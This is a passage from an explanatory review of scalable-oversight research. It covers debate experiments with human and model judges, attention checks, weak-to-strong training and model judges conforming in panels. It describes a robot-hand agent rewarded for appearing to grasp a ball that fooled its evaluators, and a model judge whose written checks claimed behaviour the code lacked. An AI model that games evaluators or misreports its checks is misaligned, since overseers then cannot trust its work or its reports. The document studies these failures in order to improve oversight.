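| A planted error in an AI's ratings (*EduPanel*) | 44% | 10% | 1.13 |

The tasks are very different, and each figure combines data from many people. Still, the debate judges could barely tell whether any rhetoric was present, even though they reported bias more often than the experts reported errors.

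#### Did recognizing the rhetoric protect judges?

Only 88 of the 297 judges (30%) correctly named the side using the rhetoric. Of those, 48% had voted for that side, compared with 63% of the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that recognizing the rhetoric may have led people to discount it.

But the question came after the verdict. Someone asked which side was more biased may simply name the side they have just voted against. Suppose that nobody can recognize the rhetoric, that the 55% who reported bias each name one side, and that six times in ten they name the side they voted against. Overall, 59% of judges voted for the side using the rhetoric. So out of every 100 judges, the number who would name the correct side by luck is

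0.55 × (59 × 0.4 + 41 × 0.6) = 26.5.

About 13 of these (49%) would have voted for that side, compared with 46 of the other 73.5 (63%). The results would be almost identical to the real ones, even though nobody had recognized anything.

This doesn't prove that recognition played no part. Judges could also answer that both sides were equally biased or that they weren't sure, and the more judges who did so, the fewer correct answers luck can explain. The 72 judges who read debates without rhetoric offer a better test. If those who reported bias mostly named the side they had voted against, that would show that the tendency is strong. Liu and colleagues have released the participants' responses, so other researchers could check this without new data.

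Even if these judges had really recognized which side was using the rhetoric, that alone wouldn't have made them more accurate on average, because that side was as likely to be right as wrong. They would still have had to look at the evidence. Judges who correctly identified the side using the rhetoric were right about the culprit 52% of the time, and the others 51%.

The judges' written explanations suggest what they paid attention to. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. Most of this gap came from a story about a stolen necklace, in which a physical clue pointed to the culprit. Judges who cited physical evidence in that story were right 85% of the time, and the others 25%. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did worse than the others, at 63% compared with 76%. Attending to physical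 evidence seems to help when it decides the case, but a judge can't know in advance whether it will. Judges also wrote their explanations after reaching a verdict, so some may have found the right answer first and then cited the clue that supported it.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the first two may just have been easier.

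### What attention checks can catch

Liu and colleagues excluded 31 of the 400 responses they collected. Two came from people who couldn't say what had happened in the story, such as a necklace going missing, and 29 came from people who had read faster than 400 words per minute. These rules catch people who barely read the debate, but they can't show whether someone considered the clue that decided the case. Someone who leaves the page open while doing something else can also pass the speed check.

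A speed limit can also exclude good judges. The annotators in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared pairs of stories of about 500 words each. The fastest median time was 108 seconds per pair, which is more than 550 words per minute even if none of that time was spent on ratings. The researchers kept the data from one very fast annotator, who was trained to read large amounts of literature quickly and whose ratings did not skew the results.

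The share of people who fail an attention check depends heavily on the check. Xu and colleagues used simple questions unrelated to the task and excluded only four of 424 people. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an international survey, only about 61% passed a check that required them to read a question's full text. This difference doesn't mean that one group was far more attentive than the other.

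Even similar attention checks often give different results for the same person. In *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, Nakamura and Imai (2026) examined an earlier survey experiment with four checks. Between 69% and 81% of people passed each check, and the correlations between checks ranged from 0.41 to 0.47. If all four measure the same attentiveness equally well, each correlates with it at only about 0.66. People can pass a check by luck without paying attention, or fail because they misread an instruction despite paying attention.

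Excluding everyone who fails can therefore bias a result, especially if the check comes after the treatment and the treatment affects who passes. It may also make little difference, as in the international survey, where leaving out the 39% who had failed barely changed the results. Filtering mattered more in Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues' *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which examined human ratings of the kind developers use to train AI models. For 18.6% of prompts, removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness.

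#### Approval ratings and written explanations

Researchers also screen participants by how often earlier studies accepted their work. Liu and colleagues required a 100% approval rate on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants. Such screening does little to exclude people who have a chatbot answer for them. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 of their submissions. They found AI help in 1% of submissions, but researchers approved 99.6% of those, almost the same rate as for the rest. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) required an approval rate above 98% on two platforms, and its detection methods still flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

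People can write plausible reasons for a choice they never made, so asking for reasons can be a weaker check on attention than it seems. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses. On four of each person's 20 trials, the next page secretly showed the response they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked them to explain it. In 91% of these trials, they didn't object. Their explanations were as long as those for their real choices and took about as much time to write. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a large collection of human preferences between AI responses, used written justifications alongside other checks and removed more than 350 annotators.

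Some participants may have noticed a swap without objecting to it. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote in their explanation that the response was not the one they had chosen. Some of the other explanations matched the original choice, and nine people who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have noticed at the time and thought it was a glitch, or worked it out when the questionnaire prompted them. Either way, the problem is the same for someone using the labels, because these participants didn't report the swap in their explanations.

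#### Planting errors in the work itself

A more relevant check is to plant errors in the material people are judging. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 programming students a tool that suggested lines of code, occasionally including a deliberately wrong one. Students who accepted more suggestions with a single keystroke failed more of these checks, with a correlation of 0.73. Much of this correlation follows from how the checks work, since someone who accepts every suggestion fails every check. Spending longer on each suggestion was only weakly related to passing (0.26), and failing more checks was only weakly related to solving less of the programming problem (−0.17). Students could accept a wrong line and correct it later, so a failed check didn't always lead to a worse program.

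Planted errors also have to resemble the mistakes that matter. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 55% of ratings that were wrong by four points but only 29% of those wrong by two, so a test with only large errors would have overstated their vigilance. They rarely revised their own ratings, whether the AI was wrong (21%) or right (17%). That could mean they noticed errors without acting on them, but an expert whose own rating was already sound had no reason to change it.

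Catching a planted error shows that a judge looked in the right place, but a judge who misses one may or may not know that they left something unchecked. All 86 of Kaufman and Murali's programmers had passed three attention checks, yet they accepted half of the incorrect assertions with undiminished confidence. Researchers could measure this awareness by asking judges, before revealing the answer, what they had left unchecked, then comparing their replies with records of what they had tested.

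## Weak-to-strong training and model judges

Developers train models on judges' verdicts, so a judge's mistakes do less harm if the trained model doesn't repeat them. Weak-to-strong training measures how far a strong model can avoid repeating the mistakes of a weaker supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using OpenAI models that are now long out of date. They hoped a strong model would already have most of the knowledge a task requires, so that even faulty labels would be enough to show it what to do.

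### How a student can outperform its supervisor

Burns and colleagues first trained a small model on the correct answers to half of a dataset. This model, the supervisor, then labelled the other half. Next, they trained a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels, and its accuracy served as a ceiling. Their main measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

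PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would recover none of it.

On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40% when student and supervisor were closer in size. On the third task, predicting which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. Of the three, this task most resembles training on human feedback.

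Burns and colleagues improved the language results with what they called an auxiliary confidence loss. Instead of training the student only to match the supervisor's label, they trained it to match a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer is its current prediction, rounded to yes or no. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students. The student therefore learns the task from the supervisor at first, then trains increasingly on its own answers. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. Smaller students did slightly worse with the method than without it.

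The "confidence" in the method's name refers to the student's confidence, not the supervisor's. Once α reaches 0.5, the target never gives more weight to the supervisor's answer than to the student's, even if the supervisor was certain. The improvement is therefore not evidence that the supervisor's confidence distinguished its wrong labels from its correct ones.

### What a supervisor's doubts could add

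A supervisor that does know this could give probabilities (soft labels) instead of plain verdicts, or withhold the labels it is unsure of. Developers could instead give the uncertain labels less weight.

Whether any of this helps depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose a supervisor checks 100 programs that all look alike to the student, and every one of them is faulty. If the average label gives "faulty" a probability of q, and the student says "faulty" with probability p, the usual training loss is

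−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = q. A student that fits the labels fully will therefore give all 100 programs the average label. If that average is above 50%, the student gets every program right, and if it is below 50%, it gets every program wrong.

The table shows the average label for four hypothetical supervisors. The weights in the third column are proportional to how far the supervisor's confidence exceeds 50%.

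| Supervisor's verdicts on 100 faulty programs | Plain labels | Soft labels | Weighted labels | Only labels with at least 75% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 right and 20 wrong at random, all with 80% confidence | 80% | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| 45 right with 90% confidence, 55 wrong with 60% | 45% | 62.5% | 77% | 100% |
| All wrong, with 55% confidence | 0% | 45% | 0% | No labels |
| All wrong, with 95% confidence | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

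Because the supervisor's mistakes here are random, the student gets all 100 programs right even though the supervisor is right on only 80% of them, and it does so without using the supervisor's confidence. Confidence matters when the supervisor is wrong slightly more often than right but is less confident when it is wrong. The student would then learn the wrong answer from plain labels but the right one from any of the other methods.

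If the supervisor makes the same mistake every time, its doubt is less useful. Soft labels still give the wrong answer slightly more probability, so the student might be able to override them using what it has learned elsewhere. Withholding the labels also leaves the student to rely on other knowledge. But if the supervisor is confident in the mistake, none of these methods helps, and a student that can recognize this kind of program will learn the mistake.

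People can make mistakes of this last kind. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, nearly all participants missed one defect, yet they were about as confident as usual in judging it. A student trained on their labels would learn to approve the defect, and their confidence ratings would not help anyone detect the error.

#### What experiments with model supervisors found

Burns and colleagues confirmed that students benefit more when the supervisor's errors are random. In one test, they built supervisors whose predictions the student could imitate perfectly, and the student barely improved on them. They then replaced the supervisors' errors with the same number of random ones, and the student became much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

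In another test, the researchers added the supervisor's verdict to the text of each question, which made copying trivial. The share of the gap that students recovered on these tasks fell from about 20% to almost none with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss. This is a concern for human supervision because language models learn from so much human writing that they may become very good at predicting what a person would say. In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, but those supervisors were small models, whose mistakes may be harder to imitate than people's.

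Two preliminary tests used the supervisor's confidence. In one, Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. The supervisor's confidence was usually well calibrated, but this filter helped only when the labels were very poor, around 60% accurate, and was no longer useful at 70% to 80% accuracy.

One likely reason is that the filter discards most of the data and tends to keep easy examples. In a separate experiment with correct labels, Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy chess puzzles. The models improved on puzzles overall, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. A supervisor that labels only the examples it is sure of may leave the student with little practice on the cases where oversight is most needed.

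In the other test, Burns and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that the supervisor and the student gave each answer, and used the rescaled result as the training target. If the student puts 80% on the right answer and the supervisor puts 55% on the wrong one, the target gives the right answer 77%. If the supervisor puts 95% on the wrong answer, the right one gets only 17%. The student can therefore overrule the supervisor more easily when the supervisor is hesitant. This method beat ordinary training on two language tasks, but it did poorly compared with the main confidence loss, which gives the supervisor's confidence much less influence. Burns and colleagues did not tune either method carefully, so better versions might improve on these results.

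Later theoretical work gives the supervisor's confidence a larger role. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's errors and miscalibration. It concludes that the supervisor must be accurate and well calibrated, and that the student should not train on the supervisor's labels for too long. But a perfectly calibrated supervisor, like judge A, can still be unable to identify its own mistakes.

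Neither study used people as the weak supervisors. Burns and colleagues used models and artificial errors, and the later paper tested its theory on language models and a simple neural network. Burns and colleagues suggested having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise a strong model, but an experiment with human labels would not need children. Researchers could train a student model on the verdicts and confidence ratings that people already gave in debate experiments, and compare the result with training on the verdicts alone.

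### Interpreting feedback through what the evaluator believes

All of these methods depend on the supervisor to signal when a label is doubtful. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes a way to learn from people who don't know they are mistaken. Its example is a 2017 experiment in which an AI learned to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it appeared to be holding the ball. Ordinary training rewards the hand for hovering there. But if the developers know that the evaluator believed the hand was grasping the ball, they can credit the approval to grasping.

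Lang and Forré assume that people judge behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand grasps the ball. Each feature has a value to the evaluator, and the feedback is a sum:

feedback = Σ (how far the evaluator believes the feature is present) × (value of the feature)

The behaviour's true worth is the same sum, taken over the features actually present. Developers who knew what the evaluator believed could work out the values from the feedback and apply them to what really happened.

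This doesn't always give a unique answer. Suppose the evaluator cares about grasping and lifting, but every video leads them to believe that the hand did both or neither. The developers can then learn only the combined value of the two from the evaluator's feedback, not how good it is to grasp the ball without lifting it. They could learn that from a single additional video in which the evaluator believes the hand grasped the ball but didn't lift it. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all the observations can be added and subtracted to reproduce every combination of features that could really occur.

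Under this approach, the evaluator's confident mistakes do no harm as long as the developers can predict them. This requires very good knowledge of the evaluator, which the evaluator doesn't need to have. Lang and Forré suggest getting this knowledge from a capable AI model whose internal representations would stand for what really happened. An adapted version of the model would represent what the evaluator believes, and would have to miss whatever the evaluator misses. They consider this the most speculative part of the proposal and have not tested it.

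Differences between evaluators would make it harder still. One evaluator may see a grasp where another notices the gap, and a model of the typical evaluator would be wrong about one of them. Asking evaluators what they think happened and how sure they are would help, and researchers could also use the answers to check the model's predictions. Confidence ratings would be useful evidence of what an evaluator believed, even if they are a poor guide to whether the evaluator was right.

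### Whether model judges can stand in for people

Many debate experiments, like the weak-to-strong ones, use a weaker model in place of a person. Such an experiment can predict how well people would do in that role only if the weaker model responds to arguments and makes mistakes in roughly the way people do.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran the largest early test, with four model judges and nine tasks of 128 questions each. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. They were clearly more accurate with debate than with no help only on tasks where the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see. On other tasks, debate helped judges weaker than the debaters little or not at all.

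When the consultant chose its own answer, wrong choices convinced the judges as much as right ones, so their agreement did not indicate whether the consultant was correct. When an opposing debater argued against the choice, the judges rejected wrong choices much more often and were only slightly less accurate when the choice was right. Kenton and colleagues suspected that model judges were at a disadvantage because developers train and test models mostly on answering questions directly and seldom on judging debates. They suggested training models to judge and comparing them with human judges.

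Carro and colleagues made that comparison in 2026, with debates about the same ten topics. The people in their study became more accurate after reading a debate. The table shows six of their model judges, which answered without any instructions about what to believe.

| Model judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
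| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Below 0.01 |

Only the harm to Gemma, a small open model, is beyond reasonable doubt. GPT-5.2's percentages are consistent with a total of 198 verdicts, so its gain is a net 11 verdicts. Each question appeared twice, with the order of the arguments swapped. The statistical test apparently treated the two verdicts as independent, which would make the result look stronger than it is.

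The larger models answered most of the questions correctly before the debate, probably because of their training data, while people started with accuracy near or below 50%. A debate can inform a person who is new to the subject, but it can do little to improve a judge that is already right nine times in ten, and might even mislead it. These results therefore don't show how well a model would judge questions it couldn't already answer.

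#### Models that play the part of people

Carro and colleagues tried to make the models more like their human participants by instructing some of them to hold a true general belief about the topic and others a false one. The models' average accuracy then roughly matched that of the participants, but the models applied the belief far more consistently than people do. Before the debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 3.5% of questions when told to hold the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 on 13% and GPT-5.2 on 17%, compared with at least 20% for people who really held it.

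The models also responded differently to debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy under the false belief rose to 20%, while GPT-5.2's fell to 6% and Claude's to 8%. The instructions asked models to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that keeps its assigned perspective may just be following the first instruction, so its behavior is hard to call stubbornness and tells us little about stubborn people.

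In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues gave model judges fuller personas, with a demographic profile as well as beliefs about COVID-19. After debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for models without a persona. They take this to suggest that such judges could help supervise advanced AI. They may be right, but the judges with personas did not imitate people faithfully, since they were about eight percentage points more accurate.

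The close match between people and models without a persona is not much better evidence. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time could make their mistakes on the same questions or on entirely different ones. To use models as substitutes for people, researchers would need to show that models make mistakes and misplace their confidence on the same questions as people do.

#### Giving way to the majority

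Carro and colleagues also had model judges discuss their verdicts in panels. Some panels had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, with two assigned one belief and the third the other. After reading the debate, each judge gave a verdict and a confidence rating, and then the panel talked. Judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority.

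Minority judges who were right gave way to the majority more often than those who were wrong (29.3% vs. 21.1%), even though they were more confident on average (81.5 vs. 78.7) and faced less confident majorities. If the pattern is real, a judge can have good reason to be sure and still not act on it. But the evidence is weak, because the difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for both sides' confidence (p = 0.22), and the judges given the false belief may have followed their instructions more firmly.

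Minority judges who changed their answer had been slightly less confident than those who kept it (77.8 compared with 80.8).

The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models and personas. In mixed panels of seven judges, correct minority judges gave in to the majority 11% of the time and incorrect ones 28%, compared with 16.5% and 8.6% in panels of seven identical models. The difference between the two kinds of panel was significant (p < 0.001). Discussion also raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in the mixed panels of seven, but did not raise it in the uniform ones. Because the mixed panels varied both the model and the persona, it isn't clear which helped. In the uniform panels, copies of one model may have been persuaded by each other's mistakes.

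### When a critic helps a weak judge

The most informative recent work on model judges examines how they use arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) had a strong model answer programming and logic problems and defend its answers. In the debate condition, a second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. Neither copy was assigned a position, and the judge could see the whole problem.

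The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that accepts everything therefore scores badly even if most answers are correct. They also reviewed transcripts to see how judges reached their verdicts, and recorded how often a judge that was right had done some checking of its own.

| Strong model and judge | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked, with consultancy | Judge checked, with debate |
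|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points, not significant | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points, not significant | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge kept checking. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when given the critic's opinion. With only five pairs, and with the two conditions either both met or both unmet in each, the experiment can't show which one matters. The size of the gain also depends on how the instructions are worded. A simpler prompt halved it for the larger Qwen pair, to 7.3 points.

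Their companion article, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describes what checking involved. One program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to s. It rejected a request only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge reran the supplied examples, found nothing wrong and accepted the program. With a critic, the judge was told the true minimum and given a failing case, n = 3 and s = 3. It worked out the minimum for itself, tried the case and rejected the program. Like many of the people who supervised a coding agent, the unaided judge had done plenty of checking, but none of its checks could have exposed the fault.

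In another case, the critic correctly said that a program failed when n = 0. The judge wrote a table of checks showing that the program handled zero as a special case, which the code did not do, and dismissed the objection with high confidence. A transcript can therefore appear to show checks that the judge never made. Researchers who use written reasoning to measure how carefully a judge works should test some of the steps against the facts.

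Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the pairs where debate helped, the judges' scores came within three points of the critic's own, so a developer could apparently have got labels of about the same quality by asking the critic for a verdict without using a judge. A judge is needed when the critic might be dishonest, and must then know when to reject the critic's objections. Elasky and colleagues did not train their critics to mislead, so the experiment hardly tests whether judges can do this.

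It also doesn't show whether the judges knew how reliable they were compared with the critic. As with people, researchers could test this by recording the judge's confidence before it reads the critique. It would be easy to collect enough verdicts from each model, but even 1,000 verdicts from one model are data on only one judge. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts, but from only about eight models. The better models may well have both more knowledge and better self-knowledge, so it would be hard to tell which of the two improved their judging.

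## How much judges differ, and whether self-knowledge predicts accuracy

Self-knowledge can explain why some judges do better than others only if some judges really are better. Scores always vary from judge to judge, but people of equal ability would also get different scores by luck. If each judge is right with probability p on each of n equally hard questions, luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of

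√(p(1 − p) / n).

For a judge with 74% accuracy, the standard error of the measured score is 14 percentage points over 10 verdicts, 6 points over 48 and 2 points over 400. Judge variance is the spread in scores between judges that remains after subtracting this chance variation.

### Whether some judges are really better

The 21 human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* differed less from one another in debate than in consultancy, in both accuracy and Brier score. Khan and colleagues attribute this to consultancies in which the consultant argued for the wrong answer, where some judges did far better than others. When the consultant argued for the right answer, judges varied about as much as in debate.

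Luck could produce much of this pattern. Each judge gave about 45 verdicts, roughly half of them in consultancies, so each faced a wrong consultant only about 11 times. Judges were also less accurate against wrong consultants. At least 74% of the mistakes in consultancy came in those sessions, so judges were right in no more than about 67% of them. Chance alone would then give the scores of equally able judges a standard deviation of about 14 points against wrong consultants, compared with 7 points in debate. Khan and colleagues plotted the judges' scores without correcting for luck, so the plots don't show how much of the spread comes from real differences between judges.

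Any real differences between judges may be in trust more than in skill. A judge who tends to believe consultants does well when they are right and badly when they are wrong, and a sceptic does the reverse. In debate, a judge can't believe both sides, so this tendency matters less. Khan and colleagues averaged each judge's accuracy across right and wrong consultants, which mostly removes the effect of this tendency from the overall consultancy score but leaves it in the results for wrong consultants. They could test this explanation by checking whether the judges who did best against wrong consultants did worst with right ones.

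The two best judges in Michael and colleagues' study were right in all 36 of their human debates between them, but this is weaker evidence that judges differ in accuracy than it seems, because the two were singled out from 19 judges for their records. Two judges chosen in advance, each with the average accuracy of 84%, would have about a 1 in 500 chance of doing as well. The chance that some pair among the 19 would do so is much higher.

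#### One hundred and six people, the same 48 questions

Recchia and colleagues provide a better test, because all their participants answered the same questions. Final accuracy had a standard deviation of 6 points among people who received GPT-4's research questions and 4 points among the rest. If every question had been equally hard, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points.

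Luck affects scores less when questions differ in difficulty, because scores vary little on questions that nearly everyone gets right or wrong. If people were right on 90% of the 36 questions that GPT-4 answered correctly and 26% of the 12 that it got wrong, their average would be 74%, close to the actual figure. Luck alone would then give their scores a standard deviation of about 5 points, in the middle of the range that Recchia and colleagues observed. If people's true accuracy had also varied by 5 points, the standard deviation would have been about 7 points. The study therefore shows little variation in judges' accuracy that self-knowledge could explain.

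These participants may have been unusually alike. All had completed a shorter version of the task before joining, and all saw the same answers from GPT-4, so those who relied on those answers would end up with similar scores.

Recchia and colleagues also modelled the probability that people assigned to the right answer. It varied much more between questions than between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between judges on the log-odds scale. The average final rating was equivalent to assigning about 77% to the right answer. That figure would be 82% or 72% for a judge one standard deviation above or below average, and 89% or 59% for a question one standard deviation easier or harder than average.

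Even the 0.29 partly reflects how close to 0% or 100% people's answers are, which can vary between equally accurate judges. If two judges were each right 74% of the time, but one always said 70% and the other always said 95%, their average log odds for the correct answer would be 0.41 and 1.41.

Small differences in accuracy are also hard to predict. If judges' true accuracy varies by 3 points and luck adds 5, even a perfect measure of true accuracy would correlate at only about 0.5 with scores on 48 questions. A measure of self-knowledge would correlate less strongly, so a weak correlation in a study of this size wouldn't show that self-knowledge is unimportant.

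Short tests of self-knowledge are noisier still. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, gave 704 people a six-question test and calculated the area under each person's type 2 curve. The area was undefined for the 303 people who got every question right or every question wrong. Among the others, it averaged more than 0.7, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.3. With only six answers per person, luck would produce a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 even if everyone's self-knowledge were the same.

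### A profile built from work records

Sinha and Pandey, who claim that calibration governs how much a reviewer adds, had far more data in their bookkeeping records. To show that behaviour alone is a poor guide, they scored each pairing of a bookkeeper with a client business on a profile built from work logs:

profile = 0.4 × (score for review time) + 0.3 × (1 − share of own decisions later reversed) + 0.3 × (score for consistency)

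The consistency score is higher for long runs of the same decision, whether confirming the model's entry or correcting it. Among pairings with few self-reversals, only 5.2% of corrections survived later review in 577, and the average profile for these was 76.2. In the other 1,211, 99.2% of corrections survived, and the average profile was 70.1.

Sinha and Pandey call the low-survival group overconfident and describe its members as fast reviewers who don't deliberate. But they had no confidence ratings, and the profile doesn't simply reward speed, since it gives full marks for taking between 30 seconds and five minutes and half marks for taking less than ten seconds.

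The low-survival group may have corrected the model very rarely. About 29% of the 541,621 reviews, or roughly 157,000, were corrections, and between 98.5% and 99.4% of corrections survived however long the bookkeeper had worked with the client. At most about 2,400 failed, an average of four for each of the 577 pairings. Because the dividing line was 85%, one failure put a pairing with six or fewer corrections in the low group. A bookkeeper who confirmed nearly everything would also have long runs of the same decision, and therefore a high consistency score. The low group's higher profile could come from making few corrections rather than from overconfidence.

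Sinha and Pandey also don't explain how they scored pairings with no corrections. If they counted these as 0% survival, the low-survival group could be mostly people who never corrected the model.

Whether a bookkeeper's corrections survive is a weak measure of accuracy. A correction survives if no other bookkeeper overturns it, which may only mean that nobody looked at it again. Confirming one of the model's mistakes doesn't count against a bookkeeper, although Sinha and Pandey include this in their definition of poor calibration.

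Sinha and Pandey made one direct test of whether calibration predicts an individual's value. They estimated how much each of 120 sampled pairings contributed to a reconstruction of the company's model. The contributions were unrelated to calibration or survival, and correlated significantly only with the number of labels the pairing had supplied (0.24). They attribute this to the model learning from a majority vote, so that removing one good reviewer seldom changes the outcome. That is plausible, but it leaves their main claim unsupported for individuals.

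The contrast between the two groups can't support the claim either, because the groups were defined by survival. Both researchers work for Docyt, the company whose system they studied, which is another reason to want an independent test with recorded confidence and known answers.

### When the same answers supply both measures

Studies that do record confidence can run into a similar problem. Suppose all the judges in a group have a true accuracy of 70%, and all of them say 80% every time. Over 30 questions, a lucky judge gets 24 right and appears perfectly calibrated, while an unlucky one gets 18 right and appears overconfident by 20 points. Across the group, the better calibrated judges would appear more accurate, although all the judges are identical. Each should expect to get 21 of the next 30 questions right. The correlation arises because luck affects both the accuracy score and the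 gap between confidence and accuracy.

This problem affects one of the best-known studies of self-knowledge and reliance on AI. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people six four-option logic questions. Participants saw an AI's answer after giving their own, and could then change theirs. The AI was right on four of the six questions. Afterwards, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right. Accuracy was 45% among those who overestimated their score, 61% among those who estimated it correctly and 72% among those who underestimated it.

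But a person who does badly by chance is more likely to have overestimated their score. To show how large this effect can be, the table compares the real results with the accuracy expected in an imaginary group whose members have no self-knowledge and are all equally skilled. Each member has a 57% chance of getting each question right and picks 3 or 4 at random as their estimated score.

| How people estimated their score | Actual accuracy | Accuracy from luck alone | Actual accuracy on six more questions |
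|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 72% | 78% | 55% |
| Correctly | 61% | 58% | – |
| Too high | 45% | 37% | 51% |

Luck alone would produce a bigger gap than the one observed. The last column covers 87 people who had misjudged their score and then received a short tutorial. Before the tutorial, the underestimators were 27 points more accurate than the overestimators. Afterwards, the gap was 4 points.

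He et al. suggest that the tutorial may have harmed underestimators by making them feel superior to the AI. But regression to the mean would have lowered their accuracy anyway. Comparing them with underestimators who received no tutorial would show how much of the drop the tutorial caused.

The same problem affects another of the study's results. Among overestimators, overestimation tended to fall as accuracy rose (correlation −0.77). Overestimation is the estimated score minus the actual score, so anyone who scores higher the second time but gives the same estimate will show both changes.

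Overestimators seem to have relied less on the AI. When they disagreed with it, they switched to its answer 32% of the time, compared with 53% for people who estimated their score correctly. Some of this difference may also come from how the groups were defined, since people who ignored a mostly correct AI would score lower and so be more likely to have overestimated their scores. However, the difference in reliance persisted after the tutorial much more than the difference in accuracy did. Overestimators switched 36% of the time after the tutorial and underestimators 48%, compared with 31% and 47% before. People who think too highly of their own answers may well listen less to advice, though this study can't show how much accuracy they lose as a result.

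### Measuring self-knowledge on separate questions

The obvious remedy is to measure self-knowledge on one set of questions and accuracy on another. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, did this in an experiment with 732 people. Participants looked at 160 photographs and gave the probability that each person was over 21. For half of the photographs, about two thirds of the participants also saw an AI's estimate. The other photographs, which everyone judged alone, supplied the measures of ability and calibration:

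calibration = −|average confidence − share of answers right|

A score of zero is perfect, and larger gaps give more negative scores.

The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 points from a baseline of 65.5%. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained a further 1.4 points from the AI. Better calibration made no detectable difference to the accuracy of people working without the AI (0.2 points per standard deviation, with a standard error of 0.4).

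Calibration therefore predicted accuracy only when people had advice to accept or reject. A plausible explanation is that people who know they are often wrong can use that knowledge to decide how far to defer to an adviser, but have no use for it when judging a photograph alone.

Measurement error in the ability score could have created a false effect of calibration. Controlling for a noisy score only partly controls for true ability, so calibration could have predicted accuracy just because it was correlated with ability. Caplin and colleagues point out that in that case calibration would also have predicted accuracy without the AI, which it did not. When they corrected for measurement error, the estimated effect of calibration became larger and less precise but remained significant.

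The researchers also estimated how much miscalibration contributes to differences between people. Without the AI, the gap in predicted accuracy between people at the 75th and 25th percentiles was 5.8 points. The AI reduced this to 3.9 points. In a simulation where everyone was perfectly calibrated, it fell to 2.3. The simulation assumes that the link between calibration and benefit is causal. The experiment didn't test this, because the researchers randomly assigned the AI but not calibration.

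#### Radiologists reading X-rays

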